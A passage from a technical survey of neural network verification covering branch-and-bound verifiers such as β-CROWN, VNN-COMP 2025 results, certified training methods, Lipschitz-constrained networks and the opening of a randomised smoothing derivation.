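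β-CROWN solves this by adding the split constraint to the objective, weighted by a multiplier β that is zero or positive. Within the case, β(x1 − x2) is never negative, so adding it gives another valid upper bound:

g ≤ (β − ½)·x1 + (1.5 − β)·x2 + 1

For any β from ½ to 1.5, the largest value over the box is 2, which is the exact maximum for this case.

This is the same Lagrangian relaxation used in the dual approach, but applied to an inequality instead of the equations between layers, so β can't be negative. The verifier improves all the β values and the slopes α together by gradient steps, resetting any negative β to zero.

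Once every unstable neuron is split, the best multipliers give the optimum of the linear program for each case. β-CROWN can therefore, in principle, settle every case without a separate solver. If no input produces a case's combination of signs, suitable multipliers can make the bound arbitrarily low, and the verifier closes the case.

### Cutting planes and clipping

A cutting plane is an extra linear inequality that removes part of a relaxation without removing any counterexample, such as ReLU(x1 + x2) ≤ 1 + x2 from the previous section. An ordinary backward pass cannot include inequalities that link arbitrary neurons, so GCP-CROWN gives each inequality its own nonnegative multiplier, as β-CROWN does for splits.

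BICCOS derives cuts from cases that the verifier has already closed. Suppose it has closed the case in which neurons 1 and 2 are active and neuron 3 is inactive. Any remaining counterexample must then satisfy

δ1 + δ2 + (1 − δ3) ≤ 2

This inequality applies in every other part of the tree. If the proof of the closed case does not need the split on neuron 2, the verifier can drop that neuron and use δ1 + (1 − δ3) ≤ 1, which excludes twice as many combinations. These cuts may remove values that the real network produces, but none of those values violates the specification.

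Clip-and-Verify, which α,β-CROWN added in 2025, also uses a bound that failed to prove the property to shrink the problem. CROWN's pass on the example gave f ≤ x1 + 2. Any input with f > 2.5 must therefore have x1 > 0.5, and the verifier can discard the left three quarters of the box. In the remaining part, z1 and z2 both lie between −0.5 and 2, and the new triangles give

f ≤ 1.6·x1 + 0.8 ≤ 2.4

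This proves the claim without splitting on any neuron. In the competition report, the α,β-CROWN team says the technique can more than halve both the problem size and the running time when verifying the stability of neural controllers.

### Other activation functions

A sigmoid has no point where it changes from one straight line to another. GenBaB, another part of α,β-CROWN, extends branch and bound to general nonlinear functions by splitting a neuron's input range and bounding the function with new upper and lower lines in each part.

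Splitting the input range tightens the linear bounds on the square function. For z between 0 and 2, the line 2z lies above z² and the line 2z − 1 lies below it, with a gap of 1 between them. If the verifier splits the range at z = 1, parallel lines with a gap of only 0.25 can bound z² in each half. The gap shrinks with every split but never disappears, so a verifier can prove a property that holds with some margin but may never settle one whose largest violation is exactly zero.

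### Choosing where to split

If the verifier splits on a poorly chosen neuron near the top of the tree, it may have to repeat the same work in both branches. The BaBSR heuristic therefore makes a quick estimate of how much each split would improve the bound. Filtered smart branching, or FSB, takes the best candidates from that estimate and computes the bounds that each split would actually give. Researchers have also used graph neural networks to choose neurons, but these must be trained in advance and tend to suit problems like those they were trained on.

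Davis, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Lookahead Branching for Neural Network Verification*, try two levels of splits before choosing one. They do this only near the top of the tree, where a good choice saves the most work, and score each candidate by its progress in both branches. In Marabou, if a split would settle the signs of *a* neurons in one branch and *b* in the other, its score is *ab*/(*a* + *b* + 1). This score is higher for balanced splits. Settling nine neurons in one branch and one in the other scores 0.8, while settling five in each scores 2.3.

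The trial splits can also determine the state of other neurons. If a neuron's lower limit is at least zero in both branches of a trial split, the neuron is active throughout the original case, whichever split the verifier chooses.

The benefit of lookahead depends on the verifier and the problem. On one set of 235 problems, it raised the number that Marabou solved from 30 to 47, but it made little difference on most of the MNIST networks. Lookahead cut the time on one hard problem from 538 to 66 seconds but raised it on an easy one from 0.2 to 2.5 seconds. In α,β-CROWN, it made the search about 15% to 24% faster than with FSB but solved only two more problems across six sets.

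### What current verifiers can solve

VNN-COMP runs all verifiers on hardware of equal cost. The 2025 edition had 16 regular and 9 extended sets of problems. A correct proof or counterexample earned 10 points, and a wrong answer lost 150. The best tool on each set then received a score of 100, and the others received proportional scores. A later section covers wrong verdicts caused by rounding or software errors.

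α,β-CROWN came first among the seven tools that the organisers ranked, with 1,566.9 points out of a possible 1,600. NeuralSAT came second with 1,430.2 and PyRAT third with 1,228.4. Work on α,β-CROWN began in 2020, and it had already won four times in a row, according to the University of Illinois' *Zhang team reaches new heights in neural network verification*.

The table shows the share of problems that each tool solved, counting both proofs and counterexamples. The last two sets belong to the extended track.

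| Problem set | Parameters per network | Problems | α,β-CROWN | NeuralSAT | PyRAT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu (collision avoidance) | 13,000 | 186 | 100% | 100% | 99.5% |
| safeNLP (sentence classification) | 4,000 | 1,080 | 100% | 99.1% | 90.6% |
| CORA (small images) | 575,000 to 1.1 million | 180 | 85.0% | 84.4% | 82.2% |
| TinyImageNet | 3.6 million | 200 | 87.5% | 76.5% | 51.5% |
| CIFAR-100 | 2.5 to 3.8 million | 200 | 64.5% | 56.0% | 43.0% |
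| Vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | 200 | 62.5% | 33.5% | 41.5% |
| VGGNet16 | 138 million | 18 | 100% | – | 77.8% |

In the regular track, α,β-CROWN solved 2,575 of 2,699 problems (95%), including every problem in 12 of the 16 sets. But safeNLP's tiny networks account for 40% of the problems. The shares of problems solved also differ from certified accuracy, because the organisers of some sets removed the easy cases. For example, the CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet sets leave out images that CROWN can certify without splitting.

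The number of parameters predicts difficulty poorly. The 138-million-parameter VGGNet16 was easier than the far smaller transformers, partly because only one pixel could change in some of its problems. The number of unstable neurons often matters more. The ReluSplitter tool, which supplied another extended set, rewrites a network so that it computes the same function with more unstable neurons. On a mixture of original and rewritten networks with at most 625,000 parameters each, α,β-CROWN solved 77.7% of the problems and PyRAT solved 35.0%.

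Another set consisted of networks built from random 3SAT problems with up to 100 variables, in much the same way as in the hardness proof. Three tools solved all 100 problems. PyRAT found a solution to each of the 50 problems that had one, but proved that only 9 of the other 50 had none.

Kaulen and colleagues observe that the best tools are converging on a design that combines linear bound propagation on graphics processors with branch and bound. *VNN-COMP'26 Call for Participation* (Wooding, 2026) announced the next edition of the competition for July 2026 in Lisbon. The report on that edition, *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (2026), lists at least a dozen vision-transformer properties that only one tool proved, each in less than 1.5 seconds.

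## Training networks so that they can be certified

Whether a verifier can certify a network depends heavily on how the network was trained. Wong and Kolter trained a small MNIST network with ordinary training, and it misclassified 1.07% of the test images. An attack that could change each pixel by up to 0.1 raised the error to 81.68%, and the best upper bound they could prove on the error under such attacks was 100%. The network wasn't robust, and the bound was also loose.

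Adversarial training mostly addresses the first problem. *Training Verified Learners with Learned Verifiers* (Dvijotham, Gowal and colleagues, 2018) reports an adversarially trained MNIST network with an error of 4.66% under attack at the same radius, but the proved upper bound on its error was still 100%.

One reason bounds can be loose is that a network has many unstable neurons, each of which needs a relaxation or a split. In *CTBENCH*, a benchmark of training methods, Mao, Balauca and Vechev (2024) estimated the number of unstable neurons by feeding networks 50 randomly altered copies of each image and counting the neurons that switched between active and inactive. On MNIST at radius 0.1, a network trained on interval bounds had about a third as many unstable neurons as one trained on attacked images.

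Certified training puts an upper bound on the worst case into the loss, the quantity that training minimises. A change of weights that tightens the bound then counts as progress, even if the true worst case stays the same. To see the effect on the two-ReLU example, replace the weight on x2 by a number w that training can change:

f(x1, x2) = ReLU(x1 + w·x2) + ReLU(x1 − w·x2)

The original network has w = 1. For any w from 0 to 1, the true maximum over the box is 2. The interval bound is 2 + 2w, because the input to each ReLU can reach 1 + w. Gradient descent on this bound lowers w, and at w = 0.25 the bound is 2.5, just low enough to prove the claim f ≤ 2.5. The triangle bound is 2 + w, so it proves the same claim at w = 0.5.

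The lower weight also makes the network less responsive to x2. Its output at (0, 1) is w, which falls from 1 to 0.25. If the task depends on that response, certified training reduces accuracy, and a looser bound reduces it further.

### One training step

Gowal and colleagues train on interval bounds in a loop that many later methods have adapted:

1. Run the network on a batch of labelled images to get the ordinary margins.
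2. Compute interval bounds for the current radius, and from them a lower limit on the margin against each rival class. These limits are the worst-case margins.
3. Compute one loss from the ordinary margins and another from the worst-case margins, and add them with weights κ and 1 − κ.
4. Differentiate the total with respect to the network's weights, and move the weights slightly in the direction that lowers it.
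5. Raise the radius a little and continue with the next batch.

The loss is the cross-entropy, log(1 + Σ exp(−m)), summed over the margins m against all rival classes. It falls whenever a margin rises, so lower limits on the margins give an upper limit on the worst-case loss. With three classes, for example, ordinary margins of 2 and 3 give a loss of 0.17, and worst-case margins of −1 and 0.5 give a loss of 1.46. Weighted equally (κ = ½), the two losses give a total of 0.82. Software can differentiate this total automatically because interval arithmetic uses the same kinds of operations as the network.

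Interval training is unstable without a gradual start, so Gowal and colleagues begin with a radius of zero, where the two losses are equal, and slowly raise it to the target while lowering κ from 1 to ½. They sometimes train at a larger radius than they test at, which can improve results on new images. The training loss covers only the training images, so a verifier still has to certify each test image separately.

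### The first certified defences

Two groups independently published certified training methods for networks with hidden layers at about the same time. In *Certified Defenses against Adversarial Examples*, Raghunathan, Steinhardt and Liang (2018) studied networks with one hidden layer. Within an ℓ∞ set, the violation can't exceed its value at the original input plus ε times the largest sum of the absolute values of the gradient's entries. They bounded that sum by letting the slope of every activation function be any number from 0 to 1.

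In the original two-ReLU example, if the ReLUs have slopes s1 and s2, the gradient is (s1 + s2, s1 − s2). The absolute values of its entries add up to twice the larger slope, which is at most 2. Since f(0, 0) = 0 and the radius is 1, f is at most 2, and this bound is exact. On larger networks, finding the worst slopes resembles an NP-hard problem, so the method uses a semidefinite relaxation. On the example, the relaxation gives a bound of 1 + √2, the same as the group's later semidefinite method.

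The relaxed term depends only on the weights, so one computation for each pair of classes applies to every image. Raghunathan and colleagues train the dual variables together with the weights. Any values of the dual variables give a valid bound, so they can get a certificate from the training loss at any time. Their MNIST network had an ordinary error of 4.2%, and they proved that no attack of radius 0.1 could raise the error above 35%.

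They also argue that minimising an upper bound on the worst-case loss is safer than minimising the loss under an attack. An attack that misses the worst case underestimates the loss, so the optimiser can favour weights that merely defeat that attack. The optimiser tends to avoid weights for which the upper bound is loose, because the bound overestimates the loss there.

Wong and Kolter trained deeper networks using their dual bound as the loss, which takes one backward pass to compute once the limits on the hidden neurons are known. On MNIST at radius 0.1, they proved that the error under any attack was at most 5.82%. The measured error was 1.80% on ordinary images and 4.11% under attack. Accuracy fell more on Fashion-MNIST, a set of small pictures of clothing, where the ordinary error rose from 9.36% to 21.73%. Training the MNIST network took about five hours and 100 to 1,000 times as much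 computation as ordinary training.

### Learning to predict the multipliers

The dual approach of Dvijotham and colleagues searches for good multipliers for each image, which is too slow to repeat at every training step. In their work on learned verifiers, they train a second network to predict the multipliers instead. This verifier network receives the correct label and the values that the classifier's neurons take on the image. The loss combines the classification error with the resulting dual bound. Each gradient step adjusts the verifier network to tighten the bound and the classifier to improve both accuracy and the bound.

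Every choice of multipliers gives a valid bound, so the predictions need not be exact. If the dual constrained its multipliers, the predictions would have to satisfy those constraints too.

On MNIST at radius 0.1, this method reached an ordinary error of 1.20% and a proved limit of 4.44% after 20 minutes of training. On CIFAR-10 at radius 0.03, the ordinary error was 51.36% and the proved limit 73.33%. An adversarially trained network of similar design had an ordinary error of 39.00%, but no useful proved limit.

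Dvijotham and colleagues also tried a verifier network that always outputs zeros, which reduces the dual bound to interval arithmetic. Its proved limit on MNIST was 5.00%, compared with 4.44% for the best trained verifier network. When they put all the weight on the bound in CIFAR-10 training, the limits were 72.21% and 70.79%, respectively. Much of the gain therefore came from training on a bound, even a crude one.

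### Interval training and CROWN-IBP

Gowal and colleagues dropped the second network and trained on interval bounds alone, with the gradual schedule described above. They lowered the best proved error for a single network from 19.32% to 8.05% on MNIST at radius 0.3, and from 78.22% to 67.96% on CIFAR-10 at 8/255. For a fair comparison, they checked all the networks with an exact solver, limited to ten minutes per image, and counted unresolved images as errors.

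Interval training also required little enough computation to be used on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, reduced to 64 × 64 pixels. At radius 1/255 the proved error was 93.87%, which is poor but better than the 99.9% expected from random guessing.

CROWN-IBP (2020) bounds the hidden layers with intervals and the output with one CROWN backward pass. During training it shifts gradually from this tighter bound to the plain interval bound. In the benchmark by Mao and colleagues, CROWN-IBP certified 57.1% of CIFAR-10 images at radius 2/255, compared with 56.0% for interval training. At 8/255 it certified 32.6%, compared with 35.3% for interval training.

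### Why looser bounds can train better networks

In practice, training with tighter bounds often produces worse networks. This is surprising, because on the two-ReLU example a tighter bound allowed the network to keep a larger weight on x2. In *On the Paradox of Certified Training* (2021), Jovanović, Balunović and colleagues trained the same networks with five kinds of bounds and certified each network with the bound used to train it. They measured tightness on an ordinarily trained network as the area under the curve of certified accuracy against radius.

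| Bound used in training | Tightness | Continuous | Low sensitivity | Certified, MNIST at 0.3 | Certified, CIFAR-10 at 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intervals | 0.73 | Yes | Yes | 86.8% | 29.0% |
| hBox (exact affine layers, intervals for unstable ReLUs) | 1.76 | No | Yes | 83.7% | 20.0% |
| CROWN-IBP, without the shift to intervals | 2.15 | No | No | 75.4% | 24.3% |
| DeepZ | 3.00 | Yes | No | 69.8% | 22.8% |
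| CROWN | 3.36 | No | No | 70.2% | Out of memory |

If one bound is never looser than another, it certifies at least as many images on any given network, including the best network the looser bound could produce. With a perfect optimiser, training with the tighter bound would therefore do at least as well, so the problem can't be tightness itself. Jovanović and colleagues conclude that the losses tighter bounds create are hard to minimise by gradient descent, and they identify two causes.

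The first is discontinuity. Let y = ReLU(x + w) + 1, with x between −1 and 1. For w between −1 and 1, the true minimum of y is 1, and CROWN's lower bound matches it when w is at most zero. When w rises just above zero, CROWN switches the slope of its lower line from 0 to 1, and the bound drops to w. The gradient on either side doesn't reflect the jump, so a small step can make the loss suddenly worse. The interval bound stays at 1 for all w in this range.

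The second cause is sensitivity, which describes how complicated the bound is as a function of the weights. If the first layer's weights move along a straight line, interval bounds change piecewise linearly. DeepZ and CROWN use the slope u/(u − l), where both u and l depend on the weights, and combine these ratios from layer to layer. With two hidden layers of 100 neurons each, the bound can be a ratio of polynomials of degree up to 60,000. Such a function can have many local minima where gradient descent stops.

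These two properties don't fully predict the ranking. CROWN-IBP lacks both but did better than DeepZ, which lacks only one. Jovanović and colleagues modified the bounds to improve one property at a time, but this often made another worse, and no modified bound outperformed intervals.

Balauca, Müller and colleagues tested the explanation more directly in *Gaussian Loss Smoothing Enables Certified Training with Tight Convex Relaxations* (2024). They kept the bounds but averaged the loss over small random changes to the weights, which removes jumps and flattens shallow local minima. With ordinary gradients, interval training reached a certified accuracy of 91.23% and DeepPoly 90.04%. With smoothed gradients, DeepPoly rose to 91.88% and interval training fell to 90.46%.

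The reversal is good evidence that optimisation causes much of the paradox, but the practical gain over ordinary interval training was only 0.65 points. The amount of smoothing also has to be tuned carefully, because too little leaves the bad minima in place and too much flattens the good ones as well.

### What interval-certified networks can represent

In 2020, Baader and colleagues proved that networks certifiable with intervals can approximate any continuous function as closely as desired. There is therefore a network that closely approximates the original two-ReLU function and has an interval bound close to 2. Jovanović and colleagues cite this proof, which rules out the simplest version of another worry about interval training, that its networks are limited in what they can compute.

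The theorem doesn't guarantee that such a network is small or that gradient descent will find it. It also concerns approximation, so it doesn't conflict with the result that separate triangles can't exactly bound any ReLU network that computes the maximum of two inputs. In *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers*, De Palma (2026) notes recent work in which tighter relaxations gave networks more representational power. For a network of fixed size, the choice of bound can still matter.

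### Combining attacks with bounds

Since about 2020, the most successful training methods for ReLU networks have combined attacks, which underestimate the worst-case loss, with interval bounds, which overestimate it.

SABR first runs an attack on the image, then computes interval bounds over a small box around the point the attack found, instead of over the whole perturbation set. Suppose the attack on the original two-ReLU example finds (1, 0) and the small box has a quarter of the full radius. SABR moves the box's centre to (0.75, 0) so that the whole box stays within the allowed inputs. Each ReLU's input is then at most 1.25, and the bound is 2.5 instead of 4.

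TAPS divides the network instead of the input set. It uses intervals for the first layers and an attack for the rest, so the intervals' overestimate of the worst-case loss and the attack's underestimate partly cancel. STAPS does the same, starting from SABR's small box.

MTL-IBP takes a weighted average of the attack loss and the interval loss, while CC-IBP takes a weighted average of the margins and then computes the loss. Suppose there are two classes, the margin under attack is 1, the interval lower bound on the margin is −3, and the interval term has weight ¼. CC-IBP's average margin is 0, which gives a loss of 0.69, while MTL-IBP's average loss is 1.00. *Expressive Losses for Verified Robustness via Convex Combinations* (2023) proves that the CC-IBP loss never exceeds the MTL-IBP loss when the loss function is convex, as cross-entropy is.

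These combined losses can be lower than the true worst-case loss, so they don't certify robustness. They are used to train networks that a branch-and-bound verifier can certify afterwards. At small radii, Mao and colleagues found that the best networks had interval bounds far looser than the tightest possible bounds. Training had therefore traded tight interval bounds for accuracy and left more of the proof to the verifier. At large radii, this relationship was much less clear.

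The weight on the interval part controls the trade-off. In *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation*, Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma (2026) varied this weight on TinyImageNet, a set of small photographs. As they lowered it, accuracy rose on both unaltered and attacked images. Certified accuracy also rose at first, then dropped sharply once the bounds had too little influence.

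Two methods from 2026 use an adversarially trained network, the teacher, to guide the training of the network to be certified, the student. De Palma's method, CC-Dist, adds to CC-IBP a penalty for differences between the values in the two networks' last hidden layers. Over six runs on CIFAR-10 at 2/255, this raised average accuracy on unaltered images from 79.8% to 81.6% and certified accuracy from 63.5% to 64.4%. At 8/255 it made no clear difference to certified accuracy.

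AD-CERT, Melis and colleagues' method, trains the student to give an attacked image the same class probabilities that the teacher gives the unaltered one. It keeps the interval loss as a separate term. When both methods used the same teacher, AD-CERT certified more images than CC-Dist but classified fewer unaltered images correctly.

### Accuracy in 2025 and 2026

Natural accuracy is the share of unaltered test images that a network classifies correctly. The table gives natural accuracy, then certified accuracy for ℓ∞ changes, both in percent.

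| Method | Results from | CIFAR-10, 2/255 | CIFAR-10, 8/255 | TinyImageNet, 1/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interval training | CTBENCH, 2025 edition | 67.5 / 56.0 | 48.5 / 35.3 | 26.8 / 19.8 |
| CROWN-IBP | CTBENCH, 2025 edition | 67.6 / 57.1 | 48.3 / 32.6 | 28.4 / 22.1 |
| SABR | CTBENCH, 2025 edition | 77.9 / 63.6 | 52.7 / 35.3 | 30.6 / 21.0 |
| STAPS | CTBENCH, 2025 edition | 77.1 / 64.2 | 51.5 / 35.1 | 30.6 / 22.3 |
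| MTL-IBP | CTBENCH, 2025 edition | 78.8 / 64.4 | 54.3 / 35.4 | 36.0 / 27.7 |
| CC-Dist | De Palma, February 2026 | 81.6 / 64.6 | 55.1 / 35.5 | 43.8 / 27.9 |
| AD-CERT | Melis and colleagues, June 2026 | 79.2 / 65.1 | 53.7 / 35.8 | 40.1 / 28.2 |

Combining attacks with bounds raised certified accuracy by about 9 points over interval training at 2/255, but at 8/255 the best result in the table is only 0.6 points above interval training.

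Some of the progress in earlier papers came from uneven tuning. On MNIST at radius 0.3, the published certified error was 6.90% for interval training and 6.38% for the best later methods. When Mao and colleagues fixed implementation faults and tuned all the methods in the same way, these errors fell to 6.20% and 6.05%.

### Lost robustness or weak proof

The next table compares adversarially trained teachers with the AD-CERT students that learned from them. Teacher and student have the same seven-layer design. Attacked accuracy is accuracy under AutoAttack, a standard combination of several attacks.

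| Dataset and radius | Teacher, natural | Teacher, attacked | Student, natural | Student, attacked | Student, certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.3 | 99.4% | 93.8% | 98.9% | 94.6% | 94.0% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 88.7% | 72.4% | 79.2% | 68.4% | 65.1% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 73.6% | 42.0% | 53.7% | 36.7% | 35.8% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | 46.8% | 33.2% | 40.1% | 31.1% | 28.2% |

On CIFAR-10 at 2/255, the teacher's accuracy under attack is 7.3 points higher than the student's certified accuracy. The student's lower accuracy under attack accounts for 4.0 points of this gap, which suggests that it is less robust than the teacher. The other 3.3 points are images on which the student withstood the attack but the verifier did not prove it robust. The corresponding figures are 5.3 and 0.9 points at 8/255, and 2.0 and 3.0 points on TinyImageNet.

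Both parts are uncertain, because the attack may have missed adversarial examples. If it missed some for the teacher, less robustness was lost than estimated. If it missed some for the student, weak proof accounts for a smaller share. Gowal and colleagues show a handwritten eight for which projected gradient descent found no adversarial example in 200 steps from each of 10 starting points, while an exhaustive search found a change that made the network classify it as a two.

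The uncertainty is far greater for the teachers. De Palma ran a branch-and-bound verifier on the first 500 test images, with a limit of 600 seconds per image. The verifier certified 1.2% of them for the CIFAR-10 teacher at 2/255 and none at 8/255, though the teachers' accuracies under attack on the full test set were 73.3% and 41.6%. It certified 17.4% for the TinyImageNet teacher.

Nobody knows how many of the remaining images are robust. Weak proof methods can account for a large part of such a gap, as Salman and colleagues found on a small MNIST network trained on attacked images.

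At 8/255, a better verifier could add less than one point to AD-CERT's result, because the student's attacked accuracy is 36.7%. The student loses more in natural accuracy, which is 20 points below the teacher's. The comparison also holds the network's design fixed, and adversarial training works better on larger networks. Dvijotham and colleagues cite a much larger CIFAR-10 network from before 2019 with natural accuracy of 87.3% and attacked accuracy of 45.8% at radius 0.03.

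Different ReLU training methods also tend to fail on the same images. Mao and colleagues compared six certified networks on MNIST at radius 0.3 and found 452 test images, out of 10,000, that none of the networks could certify. If the networks' failures were independent, there would be almost no such images.

De Palma suggests that ReLU networks may have fundamental limitations at 8/255. SortNet, which sorts values instead of using ReLUs and limits how fast its output can change, reaches a certified accuracy of 40.4% at this radius. That is higher than AD-CERT's accuracy under attack, so even a perfect verifier could not raise AD-CERT's certified accuracy to match it. But SortNet certifies only 56.9% at 2/255 and 18.2% on TinyImageNet, well below the best ReLU networks.

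## Classifiers with a certificate built in by Lipschitz limits or random noise

SortNet's design limits how fast its scores can change, so certifying a prediction requires no search over the perturbation set. If the winning class leads by a wide enough margin, no small change to the input can alter the prediction, so one ordinary run of the network also gives a certificate. Randomised smoothing puts a similar limit on any classifier by adding random noise to the input and taking a majority vote of its predictions. Most work on both methods concerns ℓ2 changes, while the accuracy figures in the previous section were for ℓ∞ changes.

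### A safe radius from the margin

A function is Lipschitz with constant L if moving the input by a distance r never moves the output by more than L·r. For a classifier with scores F, winning class i and rival class j, a safe radius follows in three steps:

1. If the input changes by δ, the list of scores moves by at most L‖δ‖.
2. The vector that gives the margin Fᵢ − Fⱼ has 1 and −1 as its only non-zero entries, so its length is √2 and the margin changes by at most √2·L‖δ‖.
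3. Class i therefore stays ahead as long as √2·L‖δ‖ is smaller than the margin.

The safe radius is the gap between the two highest scores, divided by √2·L. For example, if those scores are 3 and 1 and L = 1, the radius is 2/√2, or about 1.41. *Lipschitz-Margin Training* (Tsuzuku, Sato and Sugiyama, 2018) used this relation to certify large networks and to train them. *Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026), a tutorial on such networks, also gives the rule for other norms. For ℓ∞ changes, the factor √2 becomes 2.

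Computing the smallest valid L is hard, but the product of the layers' Lipschitz constants is always valid. The constant of an affine layer is the spectral norm of its weight matrix, the largest factor by which the matrix can stretch a vector. ReLU never increases a distance, so its constant is 1.

In the two-ReLU example, the first layer turns (x1, x2) into (x1 + x2, x1 − x2). The squares of these two values add up to 2(x1² + x2²), so the layer stretches every vector by √2. The last layer adds the two ReLU outputs, which is a dot product with (1, 1), and its norm is also √2. The product is 2. Since f(0, 0) = 0,

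f(x) ≤ 2‖x‖

On the ℓ2 ball of radius 1, this gives f ≤ 2, which is exact because f(1, 0) = 2. The corners of the full square are √2 from the centre, so the bound there is 2√2, or about 2.83, which is lower than the 3 from separate triangles but still too high to prove the claim f ≤ 2.5. The rule proves the claim on a ball of radius 1.25, and the claim fails on any larger ball because f(1.25, 0) = 2.5.

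The product of norms is usually much looser than this. If one layer doubles its first input and halves its second, and the next layer does the reverse, the two together change nothing, but the product of their norms is 4. Ten such pairs would give a product of about a million for a network whose true Lipschitz constant is 1.

A large margin also doesn't ensure robustness unless the Lipschitz constant L is limited. Brau and colleagues compared an ordinary 56-layer network with a Lipschitz network on the same CIFAR-10 image. The ordinary network had a margin of 10.2, which fell to zero within a distance of about 0.07. The Lipschitz network had a certified radius of about 0.24.

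### Layers that preserve distances

An orthogonal matrix preserves the length of every vector, so a chain of orthogonal layers has a constant of exactly 1, and the product of norms is 1 too. The first layer of the example is √2 times such a matrix. Brau and colleagues sort the methods for training orthogonal layers by where they impose the constraint:

- In the loss. Training adds a penalty for the difference between WᵀW and the identity matrix. The weights come close to orthogonal but needn't reach it, so the constant isn't strictly 1.
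- In the network. Training adjusts an unconstrained matrix θ, and a formula such as exp(θ − θᵀ) turns it into an orthogonal one. In two dimensions θ − θᵀ contains a single number, and the result is a rotation by that angle.
- In the optimiser. The weights start out orthogonal, and every update moves them along the set of orthogonal matrices. In two dimensions, each step turns the current matrix by a small angle.

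Making a convolution orthogonal takes extra work. One approach takes the Fourier transform of the image, so that the convolution becomes a separate matrix multiplication at each frequency. It then makes each of those matrices orthogonal. This adds two Fourier transforms per layer.

The activation function also matters. Two ReLUs can compute the absolute value, |x| = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x), but both layers then have norm √2. The product of their norms is 2, although |x| has a Lipschitz constant of 1. Scaling the layers down until the product is 1 would make the network compute |x|/2. Many Lipschitz networks therefore use activations that keep all of the signal, such as sorting values in pairs or taking absolute values directly.

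A skip connection also solves the problem, since it lets a ReLU layer compute the absolute value as |x| = x + 2·ReLU(−x), and several layer designs of this form have a Lipschitz constant of 1. Brau and colleagues cite a 2025 proof that ReLU networks with such layers can approximate any single-output function whose Lipschitz constant is 1. They know of no such result for functions with several outputs, which classifiers with many classes need.

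Attention, the central operation of a Transformer, has no Lipschitz constant over all inputs. It multiplies the input by weights that it computes from the input, so its slope can grow without limit, as the slope of x² does. Researchers have built modified versions with a finite constant, but Brau and colleagues know of no Transformer certified at radii comparable to those of convolutional networks.

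### Accuracy of the largest Lipschitz networks

A network with a Lipschitz constant of 1 can still have tiny margins, so training has to enlarge them. Certifying a radius ε requires a margin above √2·L·ε, and some loss functions penalise any shortfall. Another method, GloRo, adds an extra class whose score is the runner-up's score plus √2·L·ε. If the winning class scores higher than the extra class, the prediction is certified at radius ε, so ordinary training with this class included encourages both accuracy and robustness.

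The largest such networks have one to two billion parameters. *LipNeXt* (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, 2026) trained them with an optimiser whose updates keep the weight matrices orthogonal. Each update needs the exponential of a matrix, which is slow to compute exactly. At low learning rates this matrix has a small norm, so a few terms of the exponential's series are usually enough. Once per pass through the data, the method replaces each weight matrix with the nearest orthogonal one to remove the accumulated error.

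LipNeXt also replaces convolutions with shifts, which move some of the channels by one pixel in each of four directions. When values that leave one edge re-enter at the opposite edge, a shift only rearranges values, so it preserves distances. Hu and colleagues prove that, with this wrap-around, a single-channel convolution preserves all distances only if it is a shift, possibly with the sign reversed.

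The next table gives accuracy on CIFAR-10 in percent. BRONet is a convolutional network from 2025, and AOL is a 2022 design with nearly orthogonal layers. A radius of 36/255, or about 0.14, is equivalent to changing one pixel value by 36 on the 0-to-255 scale. Some networks were trained on additional images generated by a diffusion model.

| Network | Parameters | Generated images | Natural | Certified, 36/255 | Certified, 72/255 | Certified, 108/255 |
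|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AOL | 136 million | No | 71.6 | 64.0 | 56.4 | 49.0 |
| BRONet | 68 million | No | 81.6 | 70.6 | 57.2 | 42.5 |
| LipNeXt | 64 million | No | 81.5 | 71.2 | 59.2 | 45.9 |
| LipNeXt | 256 million | No | 85.0 | 73.2 | 58.8 | 43.3 |
| BRONet | 68 million | Yes | 87.2 | 78.3 | 67.4 | 54.5 |
| LipNeXt | 512 million | Yes | 92.7 | 81.7 | 68.6 | 55.8 |

When trained without generated images, the larger LipNeXt had lower certified accuracy than the smaller one at the two larger radii. Hu and colleagues attribute this kind of decline to overfitting on a small dataset. Adding generated images raised BRONet's certified accuracy by 8 to 12 points, more than any design change did.

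On ImageNet, Hu and colleagues trained separate networks for radii of 36/255 and 1. The table gives natural accuracy, then certified accuracy.

| Network | Parameters | Generated images | Radius 36/255 | Radius 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LiResNet | 51 million | No | 45.6 / 35.0 | 18.8 / 14.2 |
| BRONet | 86 million | No | 49.3 / 37.6 | – |
| BRONet | 86 million | Yes | 52.3 / 40.7 | – |
| LipNeXt | 1 billion | No | 55.9 / 40.3 | 40.2 / 21.1 |
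| LipNeXt | 2 billion | No | 57.0 / 41.2 | 41.0 / 22.4 |

At the smaller radius, the largest LipNeXt's certified accuracy was 3.6 points higher than that of BRONet trained without generated images, but only 0.5 points higher than that of BRONet trained with them, despite LipNeXt having over 20 times as many parameters. The gain at radius 1 was larger, and the ordinary accuracy of the network certified at that radius more than doubled. But its certified accuracy of 22.4% is still far below that of randomised smoothing at the same radius.

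### Majority votes over noisy copies

Randomised smoothing works with any base classifier. The smoothed classifier returns the class that the base classifier is most likely to give after independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ is added to every input number. Earlier work had proved that the smoothed classifier is robust. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, found the largest radius around an input within which the class probabilities under noise alone can guarantee that its answer stays the same.

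Suppose the base classifier gives class A to noisy copies of x with probability pA, and the runner-up, class B, with probability pB. Let Φ(z) be the probability that a standard normal variable is below z, and Φ⁻¹ its inverse. The certified ℓ2 radius is

R = (σ/2)·(Φ⁻¹(pA) − Φ⁻¹(pB))

The derivation starts with an attacker who changes the input by δ, which moves the centre of the noise from x to x + δ. Points further along the direction of δ become relatively more likely, and points further back less likely. Of all base classifiers that give A with probability pA before the change, the worst one gives A to the points that lose the most probability in relative terms, which are all the points behind a flat boundary at right angles to δ.

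To contain a probability of pA, the boundary must lie a distance σΦ⁻¹(pA) ahead of x. After the change, it lies ‖δ‖ less far ahead of the new centre, so the probability of A is still at least

Φ(Φ⁻¹(pA) − ‖δ‖/σ)

The same argument, with a boundary that favours B as much as possible, shows that the probability of B is at most

Φ(Φ⁻¹(pB) + ‖δ‖/σ)

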